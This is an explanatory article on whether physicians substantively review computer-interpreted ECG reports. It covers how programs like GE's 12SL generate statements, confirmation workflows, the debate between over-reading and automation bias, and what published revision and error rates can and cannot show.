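# Measuring whether physicians really review computer ECG reports

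## How a computer ECG report is checked and signed

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made through electrodes on the skin. Physicians use it to diagnose abnormal rhythms, faulty conduction and poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Most electrocardiographs now contain a program that interprets the recording and prints a diagnosis on it, and medical staff worldwide use these diagnoses routinely, according to *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. A physician is then supposed to look at the tracing, correct any errors in the text, and sign it. This check is called over-reading. The way the report is produced makes it hard to establish afterwards whether the person who signed it looked at the tracing.

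The question concerns resting 12-lead ECGs in routine care, the ten-second tests done on hospital wards, in emergency departments and in clinics. It includes urgent tests and tests recorded before anyone enters an order. IHE's *Resting ECG Workflow*, a standard for passing ECG data between hospital systems, covers both. Exercise tests, portable recordings that run for a day or more, and continuous bedside monitoring follow other routines and are not included here.

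### What the machine measures and writes

A nurse or technician attaches ten electrodes, four to the limbs and six to the chest. The machine uses these to obtain twelve "leads", each a view of the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. It records eight leads directly and calculates the other four (lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I). In most leads, a heartbeat appears as a small bump (the P wave) when the upper chambers activate, then a sharp spike (the QRS complex) when the lower chambers activate, and then a broader bump (the T wave) as the lower chambers recover.

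GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes the next steps in 12SL, a program on the market since 1980. The program first finds every QRS complex, and a mistake here causes errors in all the later steps. It then groups the beats by shape, chooses the type that best reflects normal conduction, and builds one representative beat for each lead by taking the median voltage of those beats at each instant. Noise affects the median less than the average. If five beats have voltages of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at the same point, the median is 10 and the average is 26.

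The program marks where each wave begins and ends on this cleaned-up beat. These marks give the PR interval (start of P to start of QRS), the QRS duration and the QT interval (start of QRS to end of T). The heart rate is the number of gaps between beats divided by the time from the first beat to the last, so twelve beats with 11 gaps over 9.6 seconds give a rate of about 69 beats a minute. The program also calculates the axis, the overall direction in which the electrical activity travels.

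The program then checks the measurements against a set of rules. When they satisfy one, it writes a machine statement, a line of diagnostic text such as "sinus bradycardia". Sinus bradycardia requires P waves that have a normal axis, are locked to the QRS complexes and occur 45 to 59 times a minute. If the PR interval is 210 milliseconds or more, the program adds "with 1st degree AV block", which means slow conduction from the upper to the lower chambers. The program tests for atrial fibrillation only after it has failed to find a paced rhythm, a sinus rhythm or one of several others. The main test is whether the gaps between beats vary by more than 15% of their average, in no organised pattern, with no regular activity in the upper chambers. So if the program misses some small P waves in a patient with an irregular but otherwise normal rhythm, it can print a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

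Statements about infarcts (areas of heart muscle that have died) are graded by certainty. One way to meet the criteria for "cannot rule out inferior infarct" is an initial downward deflection in lead II or aVF that exceeds 50 microvolts, lasts more than 25 milliseconds and is large enough relative to the upward wave after it. "Possible inferior infarct" requires more than 75 microvolts. At the usual printing scale, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75 millimetres on paper. A hospital can suppress both of these weaker statements by switching on what GE calls screening criteria. This setting therefore affects how much doubtful text reports contain for physicians to strike out.

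Other manufacturers' programs use their own wording. De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, replayed the same recordings through seven programs and had to sort the statements into common classes to compare them. For example, the nearest Welch Allyn phrase to GE's "infarct, possibly acute" is "consider infarct of acute occurrence".

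None of these programs can assess the whole patient. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 people with acute heart attacks in which the first emergency-department ECG was normal in 30,759, or about 8%. A program could describe each of those tracings correctly and still miss the heart attack. This is one reason the company, in its registration with the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the output as an initial interpretation, which the physician may confirm, edit or delete. Philips likewise tells users that a qualified physician should always review the computer's analysis.

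### From "unconfirmed" to "confirmed"

When a clinic nurse records an ECG, the machine prints the tracing with the program's interpretation, such as "sinus bradycardia" and "possible inferior infarct". On GE's *MAC 5000 System*, the page can carry the label "Unconfirmed" until a physician confirms the report, and "Confirmed" after that. A hospital can choose to print "Reviewed by" and a name instead.

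The machine also sends the recording to a central archive. *ECG MUSE Procedure* (2012) describes how clinics at HealthPartners, an American health system, used GE's archive, MUSE. Each tracing joined a queue of unconfirmed ECGs called the edit list. Laboratory staff gave a paper copy to a physician or other authorised clinician, who over-read it and sent it back. A staff member then opened the record, typed in any changes, checked that it named the right over-reader, and pressed confirm. The final report overwrote the preliminary one in the patient's electronic record if staff had entered the order properly at the start. If they had instead typed in the patient's details by hand without a valid order, both versions stayed there.

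In newer systems the physician does all this on a screen. In Northern Light Health's *ECG Management Cardiologist Workflow* (2025), the cardiologist opens the tracing in a viewer that has calipers for measuring it and earlier ECGs for comparison, enters the final reading, and clicks "Sign & Close". The system then posts the professional fee automatically and sends the result to the ordering physician. The cardiologist can also read ECGs in batches, using a tool that loads one tracing after another from a worklist. At Massachusetts General Hospital, staff in the ECG laboratory look at each recording and direct it to the appropriate basket before the physician reads it, according to Kapadia and Muthal's *MUSE V9 System Overview* (2020).

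Niagara Health's *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing* describes a system in which the interpretation box already contains the machine statements when the physician opens it, along with an emergency physician's preliminary reading if someone has entered one. A physician who agrees can simply sign, while one who disagrees has to delete text, type text, or both. Agreeing therefore takes less effort, and it is also the result if the physician only clicks.

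### The physician who treats and the physician who signs

Two physicians may handle the same tracing. The treating physician ordered the ECG or is caring for the patient. The confirming physician, often a cardiologist who has never met the patient, signs the final report. This division is clear in emergency departments, where one physician evaluates the patient in real time and a cardiologist supplies the final interpretation later.

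The delay before a physician confirms the report varies. De Bie and colleagues write that electronic workflows have separated the recording of ECGs from their central assessment by cardiologists, which often delays the confirmed report. They asked cardiologists which tracings needed prompt attention, with the instruction to assume that any other tracing might wait several hours before a physician saw it. In some places, the tracing itself also used to be delayed. GE HealthCare, summarising a journal study, reports that ECGs appeared in the electronic record 144 hours (six days) sooner once staff uploaded them without waiting for the cardiologist's reading.

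Treatment can't usually wait for the signature, so the treating physician may act on a tracing that still carries the unconfirmed text. By the time the cardiologist deletes "possible inferior infarct" from the clinic patient's report, someone may already have ordered blood tests, or decided the patient was fine and sent them home. The next physician to open the record will see the right text, but the correction comes too late for that morning's decision unless someone phones the treating physician.

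The people who read the unconfirmed text also differ in skill. The *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* says that in Japan they include cardiologists, practitioners in other fields and paramedical staff. De Bie and colleagues, whose lead author worked for a manufacturer, say that less experienced physicians increasingly interpret ECGs and rely more heavily on the computer, which the makers did not intend. A warning in GE's *12SL Wave Measurement* requires a physician to review the results before they determine treatment, but doesn't specify which physician. In an emergency it has to be the treating physician, whose review may not be recorded in the final report. Some systems do record it, such as the one at Niagara Health, where the status "ED Review" can indicate that an emergency physician has the report open for a first reading.

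Sometimes the physician who orders an ECG also reads and signs it. Northern Light Health's *ECG Management Primary Care Provider* (2025) allows suitably certified primary care physicians to do this. They know why they ordered the test, but a cardiologist working through a queue of ECGs may not.

### Why real review and routine signing look the same

In a substantive review, the physician examines the tracing closely enough to have a good chance of changing a wrong machine statement. Rubber-stamping is signing the machine's report without an examination that could have changed it. The two differ in what the physician would have done if the machine had been wrong, which isn't tested when the machine is right.

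Suppose two cardiologists receive the same tracing with the computer statements "normal sinus rhythm" and "normal ECG", both correct. The first checks all twelve leads, measures an interval that looks a little long, compares the tracing with last year's, and signs. The second reads only the two statements and signs. The archived reports have the same wording and labels. The patient is unharmed either way, and an auditor who reads only the reports cannot tell which cardiologist examined the tracing.

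In the interviews for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, one physician described not looking at the computer's interpretation, while another thought that a tracing the computer calls normal probably is normal. If they carry these habits over to signing, both will leave a correct "normal ECG" interpretation unchanged.

Researchers who work from archives face the same problem. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) counted a report as modified if the final text differed in any way from the machine's, and as unchanged if a physician had finalised it without edits. This rule is clear and easy to apply to very large numbers of reports, but the unchanged group necessarily includes both tracings that a physician studied and agreed with and tracings that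 a physician barely saw. The problem also affects studies that use the signed report as the reference standard, as *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* does with the cardiologist's final interpretation. If the cardiologist signed a report without reviewing it, the study is only comparing the machine's interpretation with itself.

A wrong report that goes out unchanged is more informative, but one case is still weak evidence. Careful readers miss things, and the definition of substantive review requires only a good chance of correction. An edit also doesn't prove that the physician examined the ECG. A physician who dislikes the phrase "cannot rule out anterior infarct" can delete it from every report without looking at the chest leads. Judging how someone reviews ECGs therefore takes many reports, and preferably some evidence besides the final text.

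Review leaves three traces that an auditor can collect. The easiest to collect are the edits, found by comparing the machine's original statements with the signed version. Edits show that somebody changed the text, but how many to expect depends on how often the machine was wrong. Edits can also be lost, as at HealthPartners, where MUSE discarded all changes to the diagnosis and restored the original statements if staff sent a tracing back for a new comparison with the patient's earlier ECG.

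Another possible sign of review is time, ideally measured from when the physician opens a tracing to when they sign it. Niagara Health's viewer provides part of this information in a history tab that lists when users saved and signed a report. A very short interval makes it unlikely that the physician looked at the twelve leads, but a long one is ambiguous because a tracing can stay open while the physician takes a phone call. An auditor also has to know whose click the system recorded. In the HealthPartners procedure, the physician read a paper copy and a laboratory worker pressed confirm, so the confirmation time did not show when the physician read the tracing or for how long.

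The signing pattern is the order and spacing of signatures across a queue. Signatures about a minute apart are consistent with a physician reading and signing each tracing in turn. Twenty signatures in the same second suggest batch confirmation, in which one command signs several reports whether or not anyone opened them. The physician may still have reviewed all twenty before signing them together, so interpreting the pattern also requires a record of which tracings the physician opened and for how long.

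## Three views of what physician confirmation achieves

Physicians who write about computer-read ECGs disagree about how much a physician's confirmation adds. Some regard this review as an essential safeguard for patients. Others argue that physicians tend to follow the computer's interpretation even when it is wrong. A third group, mostly in emergency medicine, wants to stop interrupting doctors to review ECGs that the computer labels normal. Some writers hold parts of two of these views.

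### Over-reading as a necessary safeguard

In August 2005 Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist at Weill Cornell in New York, said that a physician's check of the computer's rhythm diagnosis "remains mandatory". He made the comment in a press release from NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) about his team's study of how often the computer's rhythm statements needed revision. He argued that errors could harm patients. If the program misses atrial fibrillation, the patient may go without a drug that prevents blood clots. If it reports atrial fibrillation that isn't there, the patient may get the wrong treatment. Kligfield considered the programs good and improving, but not good enough to work alone. According to the release, attending cardiologists at his hospital had checked every computer-read ECG for more than 25 years.

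American professional societies took the same position two years later. In *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, written on behalf of the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society, Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) called the computer an adjunct to the human reader and said that all computer-based reports "require physician overreading". Part of their evidence was a European test of 15 programs on a set of ECGs that included proven infarcts and proven thickening of the heart muscle. The median program classified 91.3% of the ECGs correctly and the median cardiologist 96.0%, even though diagnosing these two conditions depends heavily on accurate measurement, which should have favoured the computer.

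A program also must work with whatever signal it receives. If a technician swaps two limb wires, the tracing can show false signs of poor blood supply, and moving a chest electrode by as little as two centimetres can change what the program reports about an infarct. Kligfield and colleagues noted that a reviewing physician can recognise some swaps, particularly with an earlier ECG to compare. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, likewise did not hold the computer responsible for recording errors, and judged a computer plus an over-reader to be the most accurate combination available. Smulyan added that over-readers have clinical information that the computer lacks, but this fits the treating physician best, since a cardiologist signing from a queue may not have that information.

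Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) warned in *Computer-interpreted electrocardiograms: benefits and limitations* that inexperienced physicians who order ECGs may miss a machine error and accept the diagnosis uncritically, which exposes patients to useless tests or dangerous treatment. Schläpfer and Wellens therefore called confirmation by an experienced reader essential. A GE HealthCare page, *The role of an ECG interpretation algorithm*, quotes a firmer line from their review, that systematic over-reading "is mandatory, requiring continuous education and active ECG training". On this view, confirmation protects patients only if the physician confirming the report has kept up their ECG reading skills.

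Most of this evidence shows why a check is needed: programs make mistakes, and good readers, on average, make fewer. Over-reading works as a safeguard only if the physician who signs the report also notices those mistakes in routine practice, with the program's answer already on the page. The European test compared cardiologists with programs, but correcting a program's draft is a different task. Kligfield himself complained in 2005 that there was sometimes "an over-reliance" on the computer.

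### Deference to the machine's text

Hongo and Goldschlager published an editorial on over-reliance on computer ECG reports in 2004. The same journal issue included a study by Bogun and colleagues (2004), *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, which followed patients whom the computer had wrongly labelled as having atrial fibrillation. For some of these patients, the physician who ordered the ECG had not corrected the label, and patients received unnecessary tests or inappropriate drugs. Treating physicians made these errors, so they don't show that a cardiologist confirming the report would have made the same mistake.

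Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, claimed more broadly that wrong machine readings "lead to erroneous overreads". They compared a conventional program's reports, the same reports after physicians had over-read them, and those of a new neural network. They found that the over-read reports were much less accurate on tracings where the conventional program had been wrong.

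Stephen Smith, an emergency physician and the paper's first author, takes this as proof that the machine's text misleads the over-reader. Another possible explanation is that the tracings programs get wrong are also difficult for physicians. The neural network read most of them correctly, so they contained enough information for a right answer, but they may still have been hard for a person to read. Smith has also said on his blog that he was working with a company that writes such software, so he has an interest in the matter.

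Smith described a case in *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one* (2022). The computer had labelled a tracing from a patient with sepsis "sinus rhythm". Smith thought it showed atrial flutter, in which the upper chambers beat fast and regularly and only some of the beats reach the lower ones. He called the physician looking after the patient, who ordered another ECG. The computer labelled that one sinus rhythm too, and another physician had already over-read it the same way by the time Smith opened it. Smith thought it was probably atrial fibrillation, which a later ECG did show. He blamed the computer's influence on the over-reader. That is plausible, though the same physician might have made the same mistake without seeing the computer's interpretation.

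McLaren (2022), in a teaching article for emergency physicians, extended the warning to the signed report. The article cites a 2006 study by Anh, Krishnan and Bogun for the claim that over-reading cardiologists who aren't involved in a patient's care are more likely to accept the computer's interpretation, and are less accurate as a result. This directly challenges the remedy proposed by Schläpfer and Wellens, who wanted an experienced reader to back up the inexperienced one. If experienced readers also defer to the computer when they aren't involved in the patient's care, a second reading by a cardiologist adds less protection than one would expect.

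Smith and McLaren describe something like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own examination would have contradicted it. Neither says that cardiologists sign without looking. A physician can go through all twelve leads, still find the P waves that the words "sinus rhythm" led them to expect, and confirm the wrong statement.

They don't want physicians to stop over-reading, either. Smith advises reading the tracing first and then the computer's text, in case the program found something the reader missed. Ken Grauer, an ECG teacher who comments on cases on Smith's blog, tells non-experts to cover the printed report before they start, but allows experts to read it before or after the tracing. This advice is easy to follow on paper but harder on a screen like Niagara Health's, where the machine statements are already filled in.

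### Delaying or dropping review of normal tracings

The proposals to cut back review come from emergency departments, where a patient often has an ECG before seeing a doctor. A nurse or technician at triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, records the tracing and takes it to an emergency physician, who may be treating someone else. The physician is mainly looking for a STEMI, a type of heart attack that raises the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) and requires an artery to be reopened urgently. The American Heart Association recommends that a clinician look at the ECG within ten minutes of the patient's arrival.

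At the hospital that Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, the tracing went into the chart for the treating physician after this first look, and a cardiologist entered the final interpretation. Three physicians might therefore read one ECG, and the argument is mostly about whether the first one needs to read it.

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, suggested limiting immediate review by a senior physician to tracings that the computer labels abnormal. Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, explained that compulsory review interrupts physicians, which lowers the quality of care and raises the risk of error. That risk falls on the patient already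 being treated. If reviewing a machine-normal tracing almost never changes what anyone does, the interruption exposes that patient to risk for very little benefit. Many interruptions are at stake, since the computer labeled about 40% of triage ECGs at Deutsch's hospital "normal" or "otherwise normal".

These authors differ on how much physician review they would give up. Hughes and colleagues used the strongest wording, concluding that "eliminating physician review" of triage tracings the computer reads as normal may be safe. REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*, a commentary for emergency physicians, quotes that conclusion but interprets the study as support for delaying review. In a British pilot study, *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal ...*, Tabner, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined whether such a tracing could wait until a clinician assessed the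 patient. Deutsch and colleagues concluded that it could, and added that they did not mean to encourage physicians to forgo reading the ECG. In the study by Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues, cardiologists still reviewed the tracings later. None of this supports leaving the final report unsigned.

Critics object mainly to the standard by which these studies judge the computer. Most of the studies count a normal label as correct if the cardiologist's final reading agrees with it. Bracey, Meyers and Stephen Smith replied in a 2022 letter, which Clay Smith summarised for the newsletter JournalFeed, that cardiologists reading the ECG also miss many blocked arteries. The three wanted researchers to check the computer against an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries. A blocked artery can destroy heart muscle without raising the ST segment far enough to meet the formal definition of a STEMI, and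 Deutsch and colleagues acknowledged that their study did not directly address such cases.

McLaren's *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?* (2025) describes a 50-year-old with an hour of chest pain whose ECG the computer called normal. The cardiologist's final reading mentioned only a non-specific abnormality, so a study using that reading as its standard would have recorded no missed heart attack. But the emergency physician had seen the tracing immediately, recognised a blocked artery and sent the patient for an angiogram, which showed that a branch was 99% blocked. This case was chosen for a teaching blog, so it can show that such misses happen but not how often.

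The critics also think some interruptions are justified. Clay Smith, in JournalFeed's *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?* (2022), accepted that subtle heart attacks are rare when the computer labels an ECG normal, but preferred to reduce distractions by cutting pop-ups in the electronic record. Stephen Smith, in *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as “Normal” by the computer?*, argued that Hughes and colleagues' sample was far too small to justify giving up a human reading.

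Stephen Smith and McLaren distrust signed over-reads, yet they insist that a human promptly read every triage tracing. These positions are consistent if the value of a reading depends on who does it and how. They trust a physician who knows that the patient has chest pain and who looks at the tracing before the computer's label.

### Questions on which the views part

One disagreement is over what an edit shows. Kligfield's team treated a changed rhythm statement as a computer error corrected by a physician, and a second cardiologist reviewed each disagreement with the computer. Routine edits don't get this second review, and some only change the wording. Chiu and colleagues found that less experienced physicians were more likely to accept the automated report unchanged. They may have been deferring to the computer, or more experienced physicians may have been more particular about wording.

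Another disagreement is over why edits have become rarer. Chiu and colleagues also found that physicians modified reports from older versions of GE's program more often than reports from newer ones. People who trust over-reading can attribute this to the newer versions leaving less to correct, while people worried about deference can argue that physicians who seldom find a mistake stop looking for one. Both explanations predict fewer edits, so we can't tell from the decline alone which is right.

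The most direct test of physician confirmation is whether physicians catch the computer's errors. Schläpfer and Wellens's argument holds only if experienced readers correct most wrong statements, whereas Smith expects many to remain in the signed report. To test this, researchers need tracings whose computer reports are known to be wrong by some standard other than the signed report.

The authors also differ, mostly by implication, on whether a few seconds are enough to review an ECG. Smulyan counts shorter reading time among the benefits of the computer. The time saved could come from measuring and typing, which the program does well, or from looking at the tracing, which is the part that matters. Grauer suggests spending the first three to five seconds of any reading just checking the rhythm strip for a P wave before every QRS complex, and then moving on to the other leads.

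The last question is whether a tracing that the computer labels normal needs a reader, and if so, how soon. Even Grauer, who wants physicians to over-read every statement, advises experts to consider a more careful evaluation when the computer reports an abnormality. Careful readers may therefore already give normal tracings less attention. The emergency physicians who favour delaying review of normal tracings would make that difference formal policy. The risk depends on how many patients with tracings labelled normal have a blocked artery, and how long they would wait before someone noticed.

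## What the share of edited reports shows

A hospital that archives both the machine's original statements and the signed text can easily calculate its revision rate, the share of machine reports that the confirming physician changes. It is hard to tell from this rate alone whether physicians are really reviewing the reports, because the rate also depends on how often the program was wrong and how fussy the physicians are about wording. If they change almost none of the reports, they may not be looking, or they may have found little to change.

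### The count at Cedars-Sinai

Chiu and colleagues counted edits at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, where physicians correct the reports from GE's 12SL program by typing free text. They analysed 159,630 of the 769,088 resting ECGs the hospital recorded between January 2011 and December 2023. The 104 physicians who signed the analysed reports had changed 49,889 of them, or 31.3%. Any difference in the text counted as an edit, so tidying a phrase counted the same as replacing "sinus rhythm" with "atrial fibrillation".

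The analysis omitted almost four-fifths of the hospital's tracings. The team dropped reports that no physician had reviewed. It also dropped physicians who changed an extremely high share of their reports, such as more than 95%. This second exclusion lowers the overall rate of change, but it is probably sensible. Even strict expert panels fault well under half of machine reports, so a physician who changes nearly all of them is most likely retyping them in a preferred style. The team described no similar cut-off for very low rates. Physicians who changed almost nothing therefore stayed in the analysis, although an auditor would most want to examine them separately.

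The remaining tracings were excluded by sampling. Eight physicians had each read more than three standard deviations above the average number of ECGs. To limit their influence on the results, the team took a random 10,000 reports from each. Those 80,000 reports still make up half of the final sample, while the median physician contributed 177. The 31.3% figure is therefore the revision rate in the sample, not in the hospital's full output. The eight physicians account for a larger share of the full output than of the sample, so if they edit more or less often than their colleagues, the hospital's actual rate will be different. The rate also fell steeply over the thirteen years, so the pooled figure depends on how many tracings came from each year.

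Physicians were more likely to change reports on tracings that were further from normal. Tracings with changed reports had an average heart rate of 86 beats a minute, compared with 80 for the rest, and their QRS complexes were about 5 milliseconds longer on average. Physicians could produce this pattern by responding to the tracing or only to the text, because an abnormal tracing usually carries more machine statements to edit. Time of day made little difference. By the paper's counts, physicians revised 32.0% of reports on ECGs recorded outside normal hours and 30.4% of the rest, and the difference is statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large.

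### What physicians struck out and what they added

The team also tracked which of 69 diagnostic terms physicians removed or added. Physicians most often deleted "inferior infarct" (1,925 reports), followed by "anterior infarct" (1,371) and "sinus rhythm" (1,245). They most often added "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports), followed by "electronic ventricular pacemaker" (1,826) and "sinus rhythm" (1,619).

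The percentages that go with these counts cover only reports that a physician modified in some way. For "sinus rhythm", for example, the paper lists 25,363 reports with the term and 24,526 without it, which add up to 49,889, the number of modified reports. According to the paper's abstract, physicians removed "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of the automated reports that contained it and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%, but these figures leave out unchanged reports that kept the statement. If unchanged reports contained "inferior infarct" as often as modified ones did, physicians removed it about 10% of the time. Similarly, physicians added "prolonged QT interval" to 5.6% of the modified reports that lacked it, which is 1.6% of all the reports in the study.

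Physicians removed terms for infarcts and poor blood supply 7,290 times and added them 869 times. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the program overcalls these conditions. That is likely, since half a millimetre of deflection can be enough to trigger "cannot rule out inferior infarct", but some physicians may also delete the phrase because they regard it as clutter. A hospital that switched on GE's screening criteria, which suppress the weakest infarct statements, could see its revision rate drop even if its physicians read ECGs exactly as before.

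Pacemaker terms showed the opposite pattern, with physicians adding them 2,195 times and deleting them only 659 times. Physicians deleted pacemaker terms from 58.2% of the modified reports that had them, but the number of modified reports that mentioned an "electronic ventricular pacemaker" still rose from 446 before review to 2,036 after it. Some of these edits may only have swapped one pacemaker phrase for another, but swaps can't explain most of them because additions far outnumbered deletions. The program often fails to detect a pacemaker. NewYork-Presbyterian quoted Kligfield as explaining that the signal from modern pacemakers is very small and brief compared with the heart's own.

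The additions of "prolonged QT interval" may have a similar cause. A long QT interval can precede dangerous rhythms, and physicians usually judge it by the QTc, the QT interval corrected for heart rate. *Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* examined 53 ECGs on which the machine had measured a long QTc, and found that about three-quarters of the reports didn't include the written diagnosis. A physician who wants the diagnosis in such a report has to type it. But when the researchers measured the 53 ECGs by hand, most did not have a long QTc. A physician who adds "prolonged QT interval" because the printed number is high, without looking at the waves, may therefore be adding an error.

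### Physicians who edit more than others

Revision rates at Cedars-Sinai varied widely with experience. Physicians less than 15 years past graduation changed 24.7% of reports, those 16 to 23 years past it changed 41.5%, and those more than 36 years past it changed 28.4%. The rate peaked in mid-career, and the most senior group edited only a little more than the most junior. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless describe an increasing trend with experience, and suggest that experience may bring greater scrutiny or more confidence in overriding the program. If editing measures scrutiny, though, these rates imply that scrutiny rises and later falls.

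Individual habits could also produce this pattern. If each of the four career stages supplied about 40,000 reports, one of the eight high-volume readers would account for a quarter of a stage's reports. A physician with strong views on wording could then change that group's share of edited reports by several percentage points.

Even careful readers disagree about how much to change when they have the same material. Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021), in *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*, took 500 random ECGs from the Mayo Clinic. For each one they had the 12SL report, the report a cardiologist had signed, and the output of a new neural network. All three matched on 205 tracings, which the researchers counted as needing no changes. Three heart-rhythm specialists then judged the texts for the other 295, without labels and in random order.

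Across all 500 signed reports, one specialist wanted some change in 18.6%, another in 23.2% and the third in 34.8%. Judging reports was their whole task, so inattention is unlikely to explain this spread, which is about as wide as the one between the career groups at Cedars-Sinai. On average, these experienced readers would have changed about a quarter of the reports, mostly in minor ways, although a cardiologist with access to the patient's clinical information had already signed every one. The specialists lacked that information, which may explain some of the disagreement.

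### How often the machine is wrong

Several teams have estimated the machine's error rate by a standard other than the routine signed report, with very different results.

*Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* (Poon, Okin and Kligfield, 2005) covers only the rhythm statement. This study led Kligfield to say that over-reading remains mandatory. In 4,297 consecutive recordings at a New York university hospital, cardiologists revised 565 rhythm statements (13.2%). Patients with pacemakers supplied 8% of the tracings but accounted for nearly half of the revisions. The cardiologists revised the statement on 258 of the 343 tracings from these patients (75%) and on 307 of the other 3,954 (7.8%). The revision rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients. If a fifth of the tracings had come from patients with pacemakers, the same program and cardiologists would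 have produced a rate of about 21%.

This design counts something between edits and errors. The second cardiologist's review of each disagreement with the computer should have removed most needless edits, but nobody rechecked the tracings on which the first cardiologist had agreed with the computer. If both missed atrial flutter, the study counted the computer's statement as correct. The 13.2% is therefore best treated as a minimum. Such misses are plausible because, according to NewYork-Presbyterian, the computer had called 10% of the abnormal rhythms normal, and a reader who trusts a normal label has little reason to look further.

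Shah and Rubin (2007) reached a similar figure in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*. They compared the program's rhythm interpretations with those of two expert over-readers on 2,112 randomly selected ECGs, and found that the program got the rhythm wrong on 254, or 12.0%. It was right on 95.0% of the tracings with sinus rhythm but on only 53.5% of those with any other rhythm. In 137 of the 254 wrong reports, the experts found at least one other major error.

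Guglin and Thatai (2006) found errors in 206 of 2,072 machine readings (9.9%), according to the summary in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. Only 16 of the 206 concerned heart attacks or poor blood supply to the heart.

The rate was four times as high in the study that summarises their work. Researchers, most of them in Wrocław, Poland, used a Spacelabs machine to record ECGs from 526 adults with various cardiovascular complaints. Trained medical students read the tracings first, and two cardiologists then checked them without seeing the machine's interpretation. By this standard, the machine was wrong in 208 cases, or 39.5%. The paper sorts only 193 of these cases by type of error, which would make the rate 36.7%. In 112 of the 193, the machine missed an abnormality, and in 111 it reported one that wasn't there, so about 30 reports contained both kinds of error. The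 machine made errors in 46% of the reports for people aged 60 or over and 32% of those for younger people.

The Wrocław cardiologists worked without the machine's text, which makes their standard more independent than a signed report. They also counted a broad range of faults, including missed signs of an enlarged heart chamber. In the study by Kashou and colleagues, specialists found errors that required revision in 13.5% of the 12SL reports on 500 tracings. Counting the minor or clinically insignificant faults they found in another 22.7% raises the machine's error rate to about 36%. That difference covers most of the gap between Guglin and Thatai's estimate and the one from Wrocław.

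The line between acceptable and unacceptable reports is partly a matter of judgment. Under the scoring guide, "bundle branch block", a conduction fault on one side of the heart, was unacceptable if the report didn't name the side, but "borderline left atrial enlargement" was acceptable even when the enlargement was clear. The three specialists judged 9.4%, 14.4% and 16.6% of the 12SL reports unacceptable.

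| Study | Tracings | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 159,630 | Any difference between the machine's text and the signed text | 31.3% |
| Poon and colleagues | 4,297 | A rhythm statement that cardiologists revised, with a second cardiologist reviewing each disagreement | 13.2% (7.8% without pacemakers) |
| Shah and Rubin | 2,112 | A rhythm statement that two experts judged wrong | 12.0% |
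| Guglin and Thatai | 2,072 | A machine reading judged wrong | 9.9% |
| *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* | 526 | Any abnormality missed or wrongly reported, by the reading of cardiologists who had not seen the machine's | 39.5% |
| Kashou and colleagues | 500 | A 12SL report that specialists would change | 13.5% for major changes, about 36% for any change |

The 31.3% from Los Angeles and the 13.2% from New York count different kinds of edits, so they do not show that the Californian physicians check more thoroughly. The Los Angeles figure covers every line of the report and includes changes of wording, while the New York figure covers only the rhythm and excludes edits that a second cardiologist rejected. The Los Angeles figure is not comparable with the Wrocław estimate of 39.5% either, because the two studies used different manufacturers' programs on different patients,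 and some of the Los Angeles edits probably changed reports that were already correct. The difference of about 8 percentage points therefore does not measure how many reports physicians overlook.

### One revision rate, two kinds of reader

The relation between edits and errors is simple arithmetic:

revision rate = (machine error rate × correction rate) + (share of correct reports × needless-edit rate)

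The correction rate is the share of wrong machine reports that the physician corrects. The needless-edit rate is the share of correct reports that the physician changes. The formula assumes that any edit to a wrong report fixes it, but with the reports that Shah and Rubin examined, a physician could correct the rhythm and leave a second major error in place. Such an edit raises the revision rate but not the correction rate.

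Researchers who study how people use AI advice make the same division. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how to measure this behaviour, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. An observer can't distinguish either from good judgment without knowing whether the advice was right, and an archive of signed ECG reports doesn't show this.

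Suppose that 200 of 1,000 machine reports are wrong. One physician corrects 180 of them and needlessly changes 20 of the 800 correct reports. A second physician corrects only 40 of the wrong reports and changes 160 of the correct ones. Both have a revision rate of 20%, but the first leaves 20 wrong reports uncorrected and the second leaves 160. The second physician changed a fifth of both the wrong and the correct reports, which is roughly what would happen if someone deleted a disliked phrase wherever it appeared without looking at the tracing.

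The program's error rate matters just as much. A department that changes 8% of its reports, with no needless edits, has corrected 80% of the errors if the program is wrong in 10% of reports, but only 20% if it is wrong in 40%. Published estimates of the error rate cover almost exactly that range, so an 8% edit rate could come from a careful department or a very poor one.

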